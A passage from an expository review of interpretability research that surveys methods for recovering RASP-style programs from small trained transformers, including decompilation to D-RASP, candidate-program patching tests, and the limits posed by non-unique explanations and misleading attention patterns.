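The extracted programs were perfectly accurate on 20 of 24 tasks with whole-number answers. They scored 98% on balanced brackets and 99% on binary addition, but 67% on the div_3 task and 2% on the magnetic task. Zhang and colleagues had excluded tasks whose rules their formula search couldn't express, so the method would probably do worse on an unselected set of tasks.

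The architecture also affects which program a network learns. A network that outputs the larger of two numbers normally calculates y + ReLU(x − y). When Zhang and colleagues removed the feed-forward layers, the network learned to attend to the larger number and copy it instead. Programs found in restricted networks are therefore weak evidence about what ordinary transformers learn.

### Decompiling an ordinary transformer

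In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) translate ordinarily trained networks with the standard GPT-2 architecture into D-RASP. D-RASP is a version of RASP with softmax attention, and its selectors can contain any numbers instead of only zeros and ones.

The first step rewrites the whole network as a D-RASP program. Information can reach a layer by many paths, for instance from the input symbols through a head in layer 1 and then one in layer 3, and the program has a separate variable for each path. A variable might hold the share of a head's attention that went to each symbol, which is much easier to read than the coordinates of the residual stream. The translation is exact if a fixed linear operation can replace each normalisation step without changing the network's behaviour.

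The number of paths grows exponentially with depth. A network that finds the most frequent symbol becomes a program of 56 lines if it has one layer of four heads, and 16,201,616 lines if it has four such layers.

The second step removes what the network doesn't need, by replacing parts of the program with constants and keeping each change that leaves the output nearly the same. Huang and colleagues use gradient descent to choose what to remove, working in stages so that they never have to write out all the program's lines. They then try to replace the remaining matrices with simple rules such as "key equals query". They count a program as successful if it gives the same answer as the network, at every position, on at least 90% of inputs of up to 150 symbols. Both networks for finding the most frequent symbol were reduced to equivalent three-line programs, which average the symbols and choose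 the most common one.

A slightly longer program came from a network with two layers of one head each, which copies a list of numbers without repeats. Leaving out some special treatment of the start marker and separator, it is:

```
s1     = select(k=pos, q=pos, k == q - 1)
a1     = aggregate(s1, token)
s2     = select(k=a1, q=token, k == q)
a2     = aggregate(s2, token)
output = softmax(project(a2) + bias)
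```

Here `pos` and `token` are the position and symbol, and `project` turns a variable into scores for the possible next symbols. Suppose the list is 14, 23, 6, 9 and the network has already copied the first two numbers:

| Position | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `token` | start | 14 | 23 | 6 | 9 | separator | 14 | 23 |
| `a1` (previous symbol) | – | start | 14 | 23 | 6 | 9 | separator | 14 |

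The current symbol, at position 7, is 23. The second selector picks position 3 because `a1` is 23 there. The symbol at position 3 is 6, which is the next number to write. When nothing is left to copy, the bias makes the network produce an end marker.

This pattern is called an induction head. Zhou and colleagues had predicted from their RASP-L program that a transformer would copy such lists this way, and decompilation recovered the mechanism without using that program as a candidate.

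Huang and colleagues trained networks with one, two or four layers on inputs of up to 50 symbols. For each task, they report on the network that did best on longer inputs:

| | Works on longer inputs | Of these, decompiled | Fails on longer inputs | Of these, decompiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 algorithmic tasks | 8 | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| 17 formal languages | 14 | 9 | 3 | 0 |

These are the best networks, so typical ones may be harder to decompile. Huang and colleagues also trained ten networks from different random starts for each of the eight successful algorithmic tasks, and were able to decompile 56 of the 80. They decompiled all ten sorting networks but only one of the ten that count up from one number to another.

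Decompilation usually succeeded when a network worked on longer inputs, but there were exceptions in both directions. On a task that interleaves three majority votes, none of the ten networks passed the test on longer inputs, but two were successfully decompiled. On a task that involves copying strings with no repeated pair of neighbouring symbols, all ten passed, but only seven were successfully decompiled.

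For five formal languages in the table, the networks worked but didn't decompile, which shows a limit of the method. One of these networks recognises strings that never contain three zeros in a row, and it made no errors at any length tested. Its calculation depends on normalisation in a way that a linear operation can't reproduce. So a network may still use a short program even when decompilation fails.

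### Starting from a candidate program

Researchers can also write down a candidate program first, then search the network for parts that might hold each of the program's variables and test those parts by activation patching. In the state-tracking experiments on Pythia, for example, the patching results matched an algorithm already known from theory.

Smolensky and colleagues derive much more detailed predictions from their program for continuing a pattern. For each of its 29 productions, they predict that a trained transformer has a head with a similar attention pattern. They also predict that four of the head's vectors, including its query, key and value, match those of the compiled network after a linear transformation. They haven't tested these predictions. The layouts can't match exactly, because the compiled network uses a separate layer for each production and trained transformers do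 the task with far fewer layers.

An earlier study by Soulos and colleagues, which Smolensky and colleagues describe, shows that such tests can work. The researchers hypothesized that a recurrent network trained on SCAN, the command-translation test, represents a command as a sum of vectors, one for each word in its role. When they subtracted the vector for "twice" and added the one for "thrice", the network produced the right actions for the new command.

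Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) note in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* that there is no systematic way to choose which candidates to test. This makes it hard to give a meaningful success rate for the approach, and a researcher who guesses badly can miss a simple mechanism. For example, one of the sorting networks that Huang and colleagues decompiled writes its answer one number at a time. At each step, it looks for the smallest number above the one it has just written. If there is none, its attention spreads out, which causes a feed-forward block to produce the end marker. A researcher who looked only for the RASP method of counting smaller symbols would have missed this mechanism.

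### Comparing networks without naming the program

Sun and Toneva test only whether two networks run the same program, so they don't need candidates. Their method makes a copy of one network and changes only the irrelevant parts. It then checks whether the original network's internal values are as similar to the other network's as they are to the copy's. The comparison allows for linear transformations, so the two networks can store the same variable in different coordinates. The method distinguished six known RASP programs.

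They also tried it on GPT-2 and Pythia models with 85 million to 2.9 billion weights, using the sentences about who receives a gift. Earlier studies had found that the GPT-2 models share one circuit for this task and the Pythia models another. The scores were consistent with this, averaging 0.73 for pairs within one family, 0.92 within the other, and 0.13 for pairs from different families. If this is right, researchers could study the 160-million-weight Pythia model instead of the one with 2.8 billion weights. But two of the smaller Pythia models also resembled GPT-2 models more than expected, and Sun and Toneva can't fully explain why.

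Another test compared how GPT-2 predicts the next word with how it identifies parts of speech. The average score was 0.48. It was higher for full stops and closing brackets, which depend heavily on grammar, than for articles and prepositions.

Before using the method, someone must find the circuit to determine which parts of a network don't matter, and mistakes in this step affect the comparison. Models in the same family may also have similar internal values because they share training data, not because they run the same program. In principle, the method could compare an ordinary trained network with networks built to run a particular RASP program, but so far Sun and Toneva have compared their RASP-based networks only with each other.

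### More than one explanation can fit

More than one candidate can pass every causal test. Méloux and colleagues trained a network without attention to compute XOR, which is 1 when two bits differ. The network had two hidden layers of three units, small enough to test every subset of its units. Many different circuits reproduced its answers perfectly, and a single circuit could have several valid interpretations. Méloux and colleagues also tested two candidate algorithms, and each passed every swap in more than one part of the network.

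Different algorithms for the same function have different intermediate steps. For instance, XOR can be computed as "a or b, but not both" or as "a without b, or b without a". If both descriptions pass the tests, the results don't show which one the network uses, or whether that question has a definite answer.

Méloux and colleagues suggest that a unique explanation may not be necessary. Someone who wants to predict or control a network can use any explanation that works for that purpose, while someone who wants to know how it really works could require several kinds of evidence to agree. The XOR result may also exaggerate the problem, because the function has only four possible inputs, so there are few ways to catch a wrong explanation. Larger tasks allow more tests, but larger networks also contain many more places where a false match could occur.

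Decompilation doesn't remove this problem. Huang and colleagues decompiled ten networks trained to find the most frequent symbol and got the same program from each, although the networks' pruned wiring took seven different forms. This shows that the method is consistent despite differences in wiring, but not that only one program fits, because the method looks for a short program and could favour the same one each time.

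### Why attention patterns can mislead

Looking at what each head attends to can give the wrong idea of a transformer's algorithm. Wen, Li and colleagues (2023) show this for strings of balanced brackets in *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*. The textbook method keeps the unmatched opening brackets on a stack, and a transformer could imitate it by attending to the most recent of these. When Wen and colleagues trained two-layer transformers on this task, the attention patterns usually didn't match the stack.

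Wen and colleagues also proved that, for two-layer transformers with a simple first layer, a balance condition on attention is necessary and sufficient for the best possible predictions at every length. Attention patterns that look nothing like a stack can satisfy this condition. Networks that the researchers encouraged to satisfy it during training did better on longer strings.

The networks that Huang and colleagues decompiled illustrate the same problem with one type of bracket. For strings nested at most four deep, the head attends equally to every position, which gives the proportions of opening brackets, closing brackets and start markers. Because there is only one start marker, its proportion serves as a unit for counting the brackets, like § in the RASP program for counting letters. The network allows another opening bracket if the opening brackets outnumber the closing ones by less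 than four times the number of start markers.

In the networks for depths of 2 and 12, the heads give opening and closing brackets unequal weights. The rest of the program compensates, so the networks use slightly more complicated versions of the same counting method. Someone who looked only at the attention might think they use a different algorithm. Decompilation makes this mistake less likely because it tests the program's output as a whole, although a person still has to interpret any part that the simple rules don't cover.

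### Networks that use heuristics

Trained networks may also rely on many rough rules instead of a clean algorithm, as the arithmetic neurons in Llama 3 8B do. RASP-like languages can describe such rules. The restricted sorting network converts to about 300 lines of Python, and D-RASP can represent any GPT-2-style transformer whose normalisation is close enough to linear. But a program explains little if it has thousands or millions of lines.

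Huang and colleagues argue that we shouldn't expect to decompile networks that fail on longer inputs, because these networks probably don't contain a short program. They tested this with six networks that were almost perfect on the training lengths but did badly on longer inputs. When the program had to match the network only on the training lengths, three of the six passed the first stage of simplification. The other three still failed, so the method couldn't simplify even the behaviour these networks got right.

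Many language tasks may have no clean program to look for. When Mehta and colleagues had AI agents write weights by hand, the agents used well-known algorithms for tasks such as multiplication. But the best network for judging whether a text was positive or negative used 1,515 hand-written word patterns and a crude rule for negation. When deciding whether two sentences mean the same thing, the hand-written networks did worse than always giving the most common answer.

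### From small networks to code models

None of these studies reports using a RASP program or a looped construction to find a mechanism in a large code model. The programs that Friedman, Zhang, Huang and their colleagues recovered all come from small networks, each trained on a single task. The Pythia experiments did start from a language model, but a small one, and the task involved no code.

Huang and colleagues leave language models to future work. They doubt that a short program could describe a whole language model, but think one might describe how a model does a particular task. As evidence, they point to induction heads, which occur in real language models and work like the copying program. But researchers first identified induction heads by studying trained transformers. Zhou and colleagues wrote the RASP-L program for copying later, and the earlier discovery helped to explain it.

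Their method would also need changes to handle most current language models, which encode positions differently from GPT-2. Normalisation may be less of an obstacle. Huang and colleagues cite Baroni and colleagues, who fine-tuned trained language models to use a linear replacement for normalisation and found that performance dropped only slightly.
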